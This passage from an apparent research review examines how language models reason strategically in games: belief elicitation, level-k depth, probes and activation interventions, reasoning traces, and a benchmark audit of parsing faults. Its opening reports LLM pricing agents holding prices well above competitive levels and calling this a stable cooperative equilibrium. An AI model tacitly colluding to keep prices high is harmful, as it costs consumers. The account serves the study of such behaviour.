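Leading on price in this way also differs from committing to a price. Gemini could change its price every period, and its rivals had to choose theirs before seeing the new one, so they could only guess it from Gemini's past behaviour.

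A firm would have gained little by committing to a price in this market. In Lee's demand formula, a firm that charges *p* attracts customers in proportion to exp((2 − *p*)/0.25), and the option of buying nothing has a weight of 1. Suppose one firm commits to a price, and the other three see it before choosing their best responses. Solving the formula gives a best price of about 1.36 for the leader, which raises its profit by less than half a percent and the followers' profits by about 3 percent. If the leader committed to 2.05 instead, the others would charge about 1.37, and the leader would earn about 0.02, roughly a quarter of the competitive profit.

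Gemini did much better than that because its rivals did not undercut it sharply. DeepSeek priced only six cents below Gemini on average, although a much deeper cut would have earned it more in the short run. When all four firms charge 2.05, a firm that cuts its price to 1.50 raises its profit for that period from 0.20 to 0.34.

DeepSeek mentioned price wars in 53 percent of its note entries, and the risk of a price war would be a good reason to avoid undercutting rivals. But after period 30, Gemini lowered its own price in response to only 22 percent of new undercuts, so undercutting it was less risky than its rivals may have predicted.

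Inertia explains some of the results better. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, prices stayed at 3.00 and each firm earned about 0.03. One firm could have earned about 0.49 in a single period by cutting its price to 2.00. Even if the others had then matched that price, all four firms would have earned 0.20 each. The Gemini firms' notes described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

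How a company sets up its pricing agents can matter as much as which model it uses. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they set a price every period and saw the full price history, including their rivals' prices. Prices moved towards competitive levels when agents instead saw summaries of their own results and, every 25 periods, chose a range of prices and the probability of charging each one. In some mixed markets, one agent set a high price and the other regularly undercut it.

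Bichler and colleagues suggest that a model may choose not to undercut a rival, even when doing so would be profitable, because it expects the rival to charge less in future. To test this in Lee's market, an experimenter could replace the other three firms with a recording of their earlier prices and tell the model that these firms will not react to its price. A model that had kept its price up to avoid a price war should then undercut them heavily, while one that was merely repeating its earlier price should leave it unchanged.

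## Comparing a model's predictions with its moves

A more direct way to find out what a model expects from other players is to ask it, which economists call belief elicitation. To test best-response consistency, the evaluator has the model predict the other player's reply, works out which action would earn the model the most if that prediction were right (the best response), and checks whether the model chose it.

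Suppose a leader in the Up/Down game predicts an 80 percent chance that the follower will reply optimally to either move. Down then earns 2 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 1.6. Up earns 1 with probability 0.8 and 3 otherwise, for an average of 1.4. A leader that maximizes its expected score under this prediction should therefore play Down.

If the model plays Up, it may have gone wrong in any of three places. In the table, the follower actually replies optimally 80 percent of the time, so every leader gives up 0.2 points on average by playing Up.

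| Failure | Stated chance of an optimal reply | Leader's estimate for Up | Leader's estimate for Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | 60% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Wrong calculation | 80% | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Right prediction left unused | 80% | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The leader with the wrong prediction passes the consistency test because Up is the best response to that prediction. The leader with the wrong calculation used 80 percent as the chance of Right after either move, although an optimal follower answers Up with Left. The leader in the last row predicted and calculated correctly but still played Up. These last two leaders both show a belief-action gap, a mismatch between what a player predicts and what it does. To tell them apart, the evaluator also has to ask for the expected payoffs.

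In a sequential game, the evaluator should ask the model to predict the follower's reply to each of the leader's possible moves. A leader that answers "Left" to the question "What will the follower do?" may only be describing the reply to the move it has already chosen. In 2023, Bauer and colleagues asked GPT-4 about both replies. Given its predictions, defecting would have maximised its own payoff, but it usually cooperated. This wasn't clearly a mistake, because its choices may also have reflected the other player's payoff, so the test only works if the evaluator knows the model's objective.

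Some agreement between predictions and moves is due to chance. Kingston and colleagues calculated how often a random action would match a best response to the stated belief in their five games, and the rates ranged from 12 percent in Liar's Dice to 50 percent in Kuhn poker. Where the models' actions depended on the position at all, Qwen2.5-14B beat chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral Nemo by 17, while OLMo-2-13B was 4 points below chance. The belief prompt described an opponent that nobody can exploit, but the action prompt didn't describe the opponent, so some of the mismatch between predictions and moves may be due to this difference in the prompts.

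People's moves often don't match their predictions either. Costa-Gomes and Weizsacker (2008), in *Stated beliefs and play in normal-form games*, had people play 14 games with three actions each and state what they expected their opponents to do. On average, players failed to best-respond to their own stated beliefs in almost half the games. Their predictions showed deeper strategic thinking than their actions did.

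### Whether asking changes the move

Writing down a prediction may change how a model uses it. Costa-Gomes and Weizsacker found mostly insignificant effects of this kind in people, but a language model's earlier text is part of the input for whatever it writes next.

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) compared two response formats in repeated hide-and-seek. In one, the model gave only its action. In the other, it first described the opponent's strategy, predicted the opponent's next action and named its best reply. In a 50-round match, with one point won or lost per round, the longer format raised GPT-5.4's score as hider by 9 points against a sophisticated program. As seeker, the model gained 1.7 points, which could be due to chance.

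The longer format seems to have hurt Qwen2.5-32B. Its score fell by 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider against a simple program that repeats or switches its action depending on the last result. That comparison is less reliable because the runs also differed in other ways and one of the hider instructions was ambiguous.

Kingston and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for the belief after the action, in a separate call that did not show the model its action. To measure how much asking for a prediction changes the model's move, an evaluator can also run the game without asking. If a leader plays Down in 30 percent of games when it isn't asked for a prediction and in 80 percent when it makes one first, it can anticipate the reply but usually doesn't do so on its own.

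### How deep models choose to reason

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, separate strategic thinking into three steps: forming a belief about the other player, evaluating the possible actions, and choosing one. They tested eight models, including o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, in three games with simultaneous moves.

One game was the beauty contest, in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and whoever is closest to a fixed fraction of the average wins. If the fraction is two thirds and a level-0 player picks 50, a level-1 player picks 33, a level-2 player picks 22, and so on down to the equilibrium at 0. Another was the 11–20 money request game, in which two players each receive the amount they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20.

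Both games are well known, so the researchers added a new one without a story or a name. In the published payoff table, both players receive the same amount in every cell, so one number per cell is enough here.

| | K | L | M | N | O | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 27 | 96 | 39 | 8 | 18 |
| B | 77 | 56 | 22 | 18 | 84 | 30 |
| C | 72 | 63 | 41 | 81 | 48 | 77 |
| D | 73 | 37 | 26 | 82 | 24 | 92 |
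| E | 45 | 26 | 91 | 19 | 85 | 32 |
| F | 58 | 48 | 83 | 67 | 25 | 94 |

If the column player starts at K, the row player's best reply is B. The best reply to B is O, the best reply to O is E, and the chain continues through M to A, where neither player can gain by switching. Starting at L leads to the other equilibrium, F and P.

In the first experiment, the prompt told the model how deeply its opponent reasoned, and the researchers measured the regret of its reply. Most models could best-respond at fairly deep levels, and reasoning models did so more reliably. Many of the errors in the beauty contest were arithmetic. Widening the allowed error from 5 to 10 percent often raised the scores substantially.

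These results are good evidence that the models could evaluate actions once they had a belief. Memory cannot easily explain success in the new game. Neither can a habit of looking for the largest payoff, because the right reply to a shallow opponent is often in the middle of the chain. The game is less informative when a model chooses freely, because a row player that just looks for the largest payoff in the table picks A, and so does one that follows the chain to its end. And because the players' interests never conflict, the game can't show whether a model expects an opponent to work against it.

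When models could choose their own depth in the beauty contest, most stopped at level 3 or 4, although several could go much further. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli describe this as models limiting their own depth of reasoning. The depth also changed with the opponent named in the prompt. The table shows the most common level for four of the models, and "equilibrium" means the model went straight to the end of the chain.

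| Model | No type given | Human | Language model | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 | 2 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 3 | 2 | 4 | Equilibrium |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | Equilibrium |
| o3-mini | Equilibrium | 2 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |

Stopping after a few steps of reasoning is often correct. A player who expects others to reason one step should reason two steps, and would lose by continuing all the way to 0. A shallow answer can therefore reflect a prediction about the opponent, as can passing in the centipede game. Whether these predictions were accurate is unknown, because the models had no real opponents.

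*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) suggests instead that a model retrieves a level of reasoning that fits the kind of game and keeps it from round to round, without updating its beliefs or using backward induction. Because play differs by opponent, the retrieved level cannot depend on the game alone. But a model could have learned one level for "human" and another for "expert", and a game played once can't show whether it would revise either level.

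### A different action for every depth

We can infer from a player's action how deeply it reasoned only if each depth of reasoning leads to a different action. Many games don't meet this condition. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a game in which two players each claim part of a pool of items and get nothing if their claims overlap. If a level-0 player claims one bundle, a level-1 player claims everything else, and a level-2 player claims the same bundle as the level-0 player, so their actions can't be told apart.

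The new game, Ring 11–20, avoids this. Five players sit in a ring and each picks a whole number from 1 to 20. A player receives that number, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 less than the left neighbour's and plus 3 if it is exactly 7 more than the right neighbour's. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and picks 20. A level-1 player expects both neighbours to pick 20, so it picks 17 and earns 27. A level-2 player picks 14, and a level-3 player picks 11.

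The pattern of subtracting 3 breaks at level 4, where the best reply to neighbours who pick 11 is 18. Picking 18 earns 21, while picking 20 earns 20 and picking 8 earns 18. The sequence continues with 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13 before it returns to 20 at level 10. A model that notices the first few steps and keeps subtracting 3 will pick 8, which matches no level. Zhang and Sarkar also adapted three familiar games so that each level has its own action, but in those a model can mostly succeed by repeating a fixed step.

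The experiments tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro, with 20 runs for each combination of game and opponent level. The prompt either described the opponent's level or let the model look up 30 of the opponent's past choices and draw its own conclusions. A formula generated those choices, usually picking the opponent's best action but sometimes another. The results below use the formula's least noisy setting.

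To check consistency, another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the tested model's written reasoning without seeing its final choice, and extracted the action the tested model expected from its opponent. The choice counted as consistent if it was any best reply to that action. If the tested model had described several possible actions and how likely each was, its choice had to earn the most on average across them.

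| Game | Correct when told the level | Correct when shown past choices | Within one level when shown past choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20, modified | 49–91% | 81–91% | 81–91% |
| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 10–18% | 78–90% |
| Demand game | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.5–6% |
| Ring 11–20 | 41–87% | 55–66% | 56–71% |

When the prompt gave the opponent's level, the action a model expected from its opponent and the move it chose nearly always implied the same depth of reasoning. This comparison leaves out answers whose depth was unclear, so it may overstate the agreement. Sonnet scored lowest in every game because it usually played one level too low beyond level 4. Each best reply it worked out was correct, but it stopped one step early, so its error was in predicting the opponent rather than in calculating replies. Sonnet may even have misread the prompts, which described shallower opponents in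 words and switched to labels such as "Level 5" at about the point where the errors began.

Zhang and Sarkar conclude that accuracy falls sharply when a model has to infer the opponent's level. In the auction and the demand game, however, the low scores are probably due more to the answer key than to the difficulty of inferring the level. The key lists the best reply to the opponent's most common action, but noise in the opponent's play changes which reply is best.

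In the auction, both players pay their bids, and the higher bidder wins 12. If they tie, each gets 6. Under the paper's formula, a level-3 opponent bids 3 about 63 percent of the time and usually bids higher otherwise. The answer key gives 4, but a bid of 4 earns about 5.0 on average against this opponent, while a bid of 5 earns about 5.9.

In the demand game, two players each demand part of 20. If the demands total more than 20, the lower one earns 80 percent of its amount and the higher one earns nothing. A level-3 opponent demands 17 about 44 percent of the time and usually demands less otherwise. Against this opponent, the answer key's choice of 16 earns about 5.7, while 13 earns about 9.4. A model that best-responded to the past choices it saw would therefore differ from the answer key by one step in the auction and by several in the demand game, which is consistent with the last column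 of the table.

The noise also explains why models can seem to ignore a correct prediction. In the modified 11–20 game, each player requests and receives an amount from 50 to 70, plus a bonus of 24 for requesting exactly 2 less than the other player. The models correctly expected the deepest opponent to request 52, but in 64 of 80 trials they requested 70 instead of 50, the move listed in the answer key. This opponent requests 52 only about 76 percent of the time, so requesting 50 earns about 68.3 on average, less than the guaranteed 70 from requesting 70. An evaluator who asks only for the opponent's most likely move can mistake good play for a gap between belief and action, so it is better to ask for the probability of every possible move.

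### Hide-and-seek against known beliefs

When a model plays against a human, an evaluator can check whether the model's prediction came true but not whether it understood what the human was thinking. Xie and colleagues used programs as opponents because an evaluator can read a program's beliefs directly. In each round of their game, the model and the program each choose one of two actions at the same time. One player, the seeker, wins a point if the actions match and loses one if they differ. The scoring is reversed for the other player, the hider.

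The simplest of the main opponent programs learns how often the model chooses each action. More advanced ones assume that the model is also learning about them. In every round, the researchers know how likely the program thinks the model's next action is, and how likely the program is to choose each of its own actions. They could therefore separately score the model's play, its forecasts of the program's action, and its reports of the program's beliefs.

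Good play needed very little forecasting skill. A seeker should choose whichever action the program is more likely to take, so a forecast of 51 percent leads to the same choice as the correct 95 percent. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good actions. Against one of the advanced programs, its average score as seeker rose by 15.8 points to +2.3, and its average score as hider rose by 13.2 points to −1.2. A version that also learned to write out its reasoning improved in both roles too, but its forecasts of the program's action were typically off by about 36 percentage points, compared with 23 for a constant forecast of 50 percent.

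*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) found the same separation in repeated games. A model correctly identified a random opponent only 26 percent of the time but chose the optimal action with probability 0.87, because always defecting works well against one.

Xie and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B directly on the programs' action probabilities. When the prompt described the type of program and its settings, the typical forecasting error fell from 28 points to 10. Without that description, the error was about 23 points in a fresh set of matches. Further training that left the description out of half the examples brought the error without it to about 18 points, compared with about 22 after the same amount of further training that always included it. Only forecasts of the programs that reason about the model improved, and forecasts of the simplest program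 got worse. All of these forecasts were for recorded matches, so it is unknown whether they would lead to better play.

GPT-5.4 was also better at using information about its opponent than at inferring it. Its reports of the program's beliefs were less accurate than a constant guess of 50 percent. When the researchers replaced those reports with the program's actual beliefs, GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 52 of 54 decisions, up from 36. This suggests that the main problem was wrong predictions rather than a failure to act on correct ones, although the sample was small and a simple rule could turn the supplied belief into the right action. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found the reverse in three other models, where the best response to a belief read from the model's internal activity usually earned more than the model's own play.

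### Training for foresight

Training on forecasts improves a skill that the evaluator can check, but training on the results of games is more common. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it led to a good result. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, April 2026) proposes adding a correction for how the other player will learn. The correction is the product of two estimates: how a change in one player's behaviour will affect the other's next update, and how the other's behaviour affects the first player's reward.

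The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B by having copies of each model play two word games. In the cooperative game, a speaker names one feature of an object at a time and a listener guesses the object. A good listener can rule out any object for which the speaker would have had a better clue. In the competitive game, an attacker tries to get a defender to say a secret word, and the defender wins by guessing the word first.

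They then tested the models on seven other games from an existing benchmark. The scores below are averages of the published per-game results for models trained on both word games.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5 | 57.7 |
| Imitating example dialogues | 57.2 | 61.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.7 | 62.1 |
| With the foresight correction | 60.1 | 64.3 |

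The paper reports Qwen's starting average as 51.5, but Qwen's seven starting scores average 57.7, so the total gain is about half the gain calculated from the published averages. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, the correction added 3.4 points for Llama and 2.2 for Qwen.

These gains show that the training was useful, but they provide little evidence about anticipation. The foresight is in the formula that updates the model, and a model trained with it may have learned to choose better moves without predicting the other player's. Wang and colleagues scored only the outcomes of the games and did not test the models' predictions. Having each model predict the other player's next move, before and after training, would show whether the predictions improved as well.

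### Predicting what people will do

When the follower is a person, a leader needs to know how people behave, which may differ from both the best response and polite behavior. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested whether the training that turns a language model into an assistant affects this knowledge. They compared 120 pairs of open-weight models. Each pair had a base model, trained only to continue text, and an aligned model from the same developer, trained further to give answers that people approve of.

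The models predicted 10,050 human decisions from bargaining, price negotiations, a persuasion game and two repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Each prompt contained the rules and the history up to the decision. The researchers took the prediction from the probabilities the model gave to words such as "accept" and "reject", and measured how closely these probabilities correlated with people's decisions. After they excluded model pairs that gave unusable or uninformative predictions, the base model had the closer correlation in 213 of 235 comparisons.

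The aligned models predicted better when there was no history. In bargaining, they won 61 comparisons to 32 in the first round but lost 82 to 4 in later rounds. They also won 57 to 14 on games played only once and 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. In the one-shot games, both their predictions and people's choices were closer to equilibrium. Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment shifts predictions towards how people should behave. This shift helps until players start to retaliate, return favours and react to what has happened before.

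An assistant that makes a single offer to a stranger may therefore predict the reply fairly well, but one that haggles over several rounds may expect the other person to be more reasonable than they are. The evidence for this is indirect. The models answered without reasoning first, and the study could not include commercial models because their base versions aren't public. The people were playing against language models, although nobody had told them so for certain.

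Correlation also doesn't measure whether predictions are consistently too high or too low, which matters to a leader choosing an offer. If a model always overestimated the chance of acceptance by 20 points, its predictions would correlate perfectly with people's actual acceptance rates, but its offers would be too low.

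## Evidence from reasoning traces and internal states

A model's stated prediction may not be what guided its move. With open-weight models, researchers can also examine the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. If the model reasons in writing, they can follow its beliefs from one sentence to the next.

### Reading a belief with a probe

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, often thousands of them, that later layers build on.

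A probe is a simple formula that estimates a fact about the game from the model's activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model has estimated how often its opponent plays A. They generate thousands of game histories, setting how often each opponent plays A, and record the activations at the last token before the model answers. Without changing the model, they choose a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum is as close as possible to the opponent's true frequency. They then test the formula on games they held back. If it works on those games, the activations contained information about the opponent when the model chose its move.

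Information that a probe finds in a model's internal states may have played no part in the model's choice of move. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small language models to play tic-tac-toe and then showed them boards that can't arise in a real game. A probe perfectly separated these boards from legal ones, but the models kept choosing ordinary moves.

A probe can also do some of the inference itself. If the activations only stored a list of the opponent's past moves, the probe could still find the frequency of each move by counting. Researchers therefore keep probes simple, and sometimes fit the same kind of probe to the raw game record for comparison.

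To find out whether a model uses the information a probe finds in its activations, researchers change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this in *Emergent World Representations* with a network trained on the board game Othello. They altered its activations until a probe classified one white disc as black, and the network then predicted a different set of legal moves. If behaviour doesn't change, the model may not use the information, or the researchers may have changed the wrong part of the activations.

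### Beliefs that models don't report

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (May 2026), Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu used probes and interventions on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They had the models play three kinds of game and prompted them for an action with no explanation.

- In repeated matrix games, the model and its opponent each chose A or B at the same time. The opponent played A with a fixed probability that the model had to infer from up to 30 earlier rounds.
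- An enlarged version of Kuhn poker had three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting.
- In The Chameleon, a party game, every player but one knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and the group votes on who doesn't know the word.

The researchers compared probes with the models' stated answers on five hidden facts, including the opponent's strategy, the opponent's card and the identity of the chameleon. The probes were more accurate on all except the secret word, for which the researchers couldn't train an ordinary probe and used a cruder method.

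This comparison favours the probes. In the matrix games, the researchers fitted the probes to about 2,600 games with known answers but did not give the models these examples. If a model always overestimates by ten points, a probe can correct for the error, but the model's own statement will still be wrong.

A formula fitted to the raw game record provides a fairer baseline for judging how much the models had worked out. It did no better than chance at finding the game's equilibrium or telling two types of opponent apart, so the models must have worked out some of that themselves. But it was nearly as good as the probe at estimating how often the opponent played A. The probe's accuracy in reading the models' belief about that frequency may therefore reflect little more than a count of past moves.

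Sobotka and colleagues then tried to change the model's belief about its opponent by adding the probe's weights to the activations. They compared the resulting choices with those the model made when its opponent really matched the new belief. In the matrix games, the choices moved closer to that comparison in about 70 percent of trials, against 50 percent expected by chance. The rate was about chance for gpt-oss in poker and for the models in The Chameleon.

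The beliefs therefore had some influence on moves in the matrix games, but the models seem to have used them poorly. A program that gave the best reply to each probed belief would have earned more than the model in about 95 percent of these games. That figure exaggerates how often the models chose badly, because the comparison uses the probabilities a model gave each action, so a model that gave the best reply a 99 percent chance would still earn slightly less than the program.

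Llama's play closed 34 percent of the gap between random choice and the best possible play, while the best reply to its probed beliefs would have closed about 97 percent.

Part of the loss came from a bias toward the letter A rather than from strategy. Llama often gave the best reply a probability above 90 percent when that reply was called A, but much less when it was called B. The bias remained when the researchers listed B first. Writing the probed belief into the prompt reduced the bias but didn't reliably raise payoffs. By contrast, Xie and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 used correct beliefs well when the prompt included them.

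Good play doesn't always depend on a belief that a probe can find. In one variant, the model had to use the payoffs of two opponent types to work out which one it faced. The probes did worst in this variant, sometimes little better than chance, yet Llama chose the best reply 94 percent of the time and Qwen 86 percent.

The researchers couldn't probe commercial models, but they compared GPT-5.4 mini's moves with its stated beliefs. A different move would have had a higher expected payoff under those beliefs in 8.5 percent of trials with two actions and 28.1 percent with three. Some increase is expected, because a player who picks at random misses the best action half the time with two options and two thirds of the time with three. That would explain a rise to only about 11 percent, so the larger games seem to have made it harder for the model to act on its stated beliefs. An evaluator who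 tests only two-action games, such as Up/Down, could miss this problem.

### Following a belief through written reasoning

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (November 2026), Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube studied how a model's beliefs change as it reasons. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 5, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone cooperator gets 0. The prompt showed the last ten rounds and gave a 70 percent chance that the game would continue after each round.

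The model faced five fixed opponents in 50 games each. One always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. A tit-for-tat opponent copied the model's last move, and a "grim" opponent cooperated until the model's first defection and always defected after that.

The researchers cut off the model's reasoning after each sentence and asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about the type of opponent and one about the action. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer. These probabilities are closer to stated beliefs than to probe results, but they show when a belief forms.

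| Opponent | Identified correctly, before and after reasoning | Probability of best action, before and after | Belief settled, share of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 91%, 96% | 34%, 94% | 29% |
| Always cooperates | 2%, 88% | 27%, 83% | 40% |
| Random | 0%, 26% | 32%, 87% | 67% |
| Grim | 10%, 21% | 41%, 88% | 82% |
| Tit-for-tat | 49%, 51% | 71%, 35% | 88% |

The last column gives medians. The action probabilities typically kept changing until 98 percent of the way through the reasoning. Changes in the belief predicted later changes in the action better than the other way around, which fits the idea that the model first identifies its opponent and then chooses a move.

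In most conditions, the model was more likely to take the best action when it gave the true opponent a probability of at least one half. This mattered most when the best action was to cooperate, because the model tended to defect when in doubt. The 88 percent against the grim opponent is less impressive than it looks, because the model's first defection triggers permanent retaliation, after which defecting is the best reply.

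Tit-for-tat was the only opponent against which reasoning made play worse. In 94.6 percent of the rounds where the model's final answer misidentified its opponent, it had identified the opponent correctly earlier in its reasoning. In one round, the model was almost certain it was playing tit-for-tat until it reread one of its own earlier defections and reasoned its way to a different answer.

The evidence also got worse as the game went on, partly because of the model's own moves. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the history in the prompt looks the same whether the opponent copies moves or always defects. The model could have found out which opponent it faced by cooperating.

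If both players keep defecting, the model can expect about 3.3 more points. If the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, a model that cooperates from now on scores 0 this round and 3 in each later round, for an expected total of 7. If the opponent always defects, trying cooperation once loses the model 1 point. Cooperation is therefore worth trying if the chance that the opponent is playing tit-for-tat is above about 21 percent.

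In rounds 21 to 30, the model still assigned an average probability of 43 percent to tit-for-tat but 73 percent to defecting. These averages combine games where the model was fairly sure of tit-for-tat with games where it had ruled that strategy out, so they don't show that it ignored its belief in any one game. Still, the worst result came against an opponent whose next move depended on the model's current move, which is the situation a first mover always faces.

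Tirapongprasert and colleagues also used a technique that estimates from a layer's activations which words the model is disposed to write. In one round against tit-for-tat, words such as "exploit" appeared in these estimates 605 tokens before the model wrote them. Words about punishment appeared in 74 percent of the segments of reasoning against the random opponent, about 70 percent against tit-for-tat, and under 60 percent against the opponents that always made the same move. Because the random opponent never punishes anyone, the higher rate against tit-for-tat than against the unchanging opponents is only weak evidence that the model expected a reaction to its move.

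### Settling on an action

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found that a model often settles on an action long before it stops reasoning. They had gpt-oss-20b navigate a single-player grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. At many points in the reasoning, they forced the model to answer and recorded which action it preferred.

Across 1,276 decisions, the model's preferred action stopped changing at a median of 49 percent of the way through the reasoning. When the model explicitly named its choice, its preferred action had usually stopped changing much earlier, by a median of 523 tokens.

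The studies used different tasks and different definitions of a settled action, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the 98 percent in the prisoner's dilemma. Okcu and colleagues counted an action as settled once it stayed the favourite, while Tirapongprasert and colleagues did so only once its probability stopped changing. While the probability of a model's favourite action is rising from 60 to 90 percent, the action is settled by the first definition but not by the second.

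Few changes in the model's preferred action in the grid followed a corrected belief. The researchers asked the model six questions about its situation, such as whether it held the key. Only 14 of the 682 changes came with any answer switching between right and wrong. In 66 of the 161 switches from a good action to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct.

The text after the settling point may still matter, because new text can change the answer. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model almost always switched if its confidence in its eventual action had been below 85 percent, and it switched in 62.5 percent of cases even when its confidence had been at least 95 percent. A neutral sentence changed the answer in under 10 percent of cases.

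Changing the activations had much less effect. An adjustment meant to produce a particular action succeeded in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as a random adjustment of equal size. The researchers made these adjustments at a place where they could easily read how decided the model was, which is different from which action it preferred. Replacing all the activations for up to the last 12 tokens of reasoning with those from another decision worked better, redirecting 20.8 percent of choices.

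### What to look for in a first mover

Most of these experiments used simultaneous games or a task with no opponent. Nagar and Tan studied tic-tac-toe, where players take turns, and found that the main patterns in their best model's activations reflected whose turn it was and how full the board was. Situations such as having to block the opponent's win showed up only weakly.

Researchers would look inside the model that moves first for a representation of the follower's reply, and check whether altering that representation changes the first move. No published study seems to have found such a representation in a language model. The closest work comes from a chess program and from experiments on generosity.

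Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the part of the program Leela Chess Zero that picks a move without searching through possible continuations. They took difficult puzzles and changed each board slightly, such as by removing a piece, so that Leela preferred a different move. They then used a technique called activation patching, running the original puzzle but replacing the activations for a single square with those from the changed board.

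The copied square often mattered most when it was the destination of Leela's next move after the opponent's reply. On average, the effect was large enough to cut the probability of the right first move from 50 percent to about 13 percent. A probe could also identify that later move with 92 percent accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work and found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play.

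However, the squares involved in the opponent's reply weren't especially important. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may have been obvious, or that removing the opponent's best reply doesn't make a winning first move any worse. A good test for a first mover therefore needs a game where the best first move depends on how the opponent will reply. Finding look-ahead in a network also wouldn't show that it determines the move, because learned preferences may override it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that this happens in Leela.

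The closest language-model study is Sun and Zhang's *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026). They had Qwen 2.5-7B answer questions under instructions to expect either generosity or selfishness from others, and took the average difference between the two sets of activations. Adding this difference to the model's activations as it ran changed how much the model predicted another player would give. They didn't report whether this also changed the model's own first move.

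Researchers could settle that by using the same tools to compare a trust game with a dictator game. In a trust game, the first player sends money, which is tripled, and the second player decides how much to return. A model that expects the second player to be more generous should send more. In a dictator game, the recipient can't respond, so the same change in expectations should not affect how much the model gives.

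The dictator game is a necessary check because researchers can change a model's first move without changing the reply it expects. When Zhang and colleagues strengthened the pattern they had found for generous choices in the dictator game, Llama 3.1 8B's average investment in a trust game rose from 16.4 to 43.2 percent of its money. When they reversed the pattern, it fell to 2.8 percent. Both changes could have occurred without the model considering what it would get back.

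For a stricter check, researchers could use the Up/Down game, find the activations that represent the follower's reply to Down, and alter them to represent Left instead of Right. The leader should then switch from Down to Up, because Down earns 0 if the follower replies Left. But an alteration that only made the model more likely to choose Up, without changing the predicted reply, would have the same effect.

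To tell these apart, researchers can swap the leader's two payoffs for Down, so that the leader earns 2 if the follower plays Left and 0 if the follower plays Right. The follower's payoffs stay the same.

| Leader's payoffs from Down | Right move if it expects Right after Down | Right move if it expects Left after Down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for Left, 2 for Right | Down | Up |
| 2 for Left, 0 for Right | Up | Down |

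The same alteration should now push the leader towards Up in one game and Down in the other. A general preference for Up, for a letter or for generosity would push it the same way in both.

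## Errors found in game-based tests

The result of a game-based test depends on software that runs the game, records each move and compares it with a right answer, whether the evaluator counts a model's choices or alters its activations. Faults in that software can produce results that look just like strategy. In the best-documented case, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their own benchmark. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, they went back to the raw transcripts of 1,855 games and withdrew most of the main results they had published in March.

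The benchmark consisted of a bluffing game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a word-matching game and a clue-giving game, with an auction as a control. Seven models, including GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking, played these games in February.

### Empty answers that became moves

Each answer could use at most 1,024 tokens, including hidden reasoning. A model that used them all on reasoning returned no answer, and the parser (the program that reads each answer) then filled in a default move without flagging it.

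| Game | Default move | Share of Kimi K2's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Bluffing game | Claim the lowest number, which is never a bluff | 99.5% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 78% |
| Auction | Bid the equilibrium amount | 89% |

GPT-5 mini had the same problem in 86 percent of its moves in the bluffing game.

These defaults could be mistaken for skill. In the auction, a model that gave no answer seemed to bid perfectly. In the prisoner's dilemma, the number of empty answers rose from 82 in the first two rounds to 239 in rounds 9 and 10, and nearly all of them were Kimi K2's. Its cooperation therefore seemed to fall from 77 percent to 5 percent over 15 rounds, as it might well for a player who looks ahead to the end of the game. The first version of the paper praised the timing of its apparent defections.

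The defaults also distorted the results of models that did answer. Easy wins against opponents playing default moves raised these models' bluffing ratings by 43 to 176 points, on a scale where a 50-point lead means winning about 57 percent of games. The default moves also went into the history that these models saw, so some of their later moves responded to choices no model had made.

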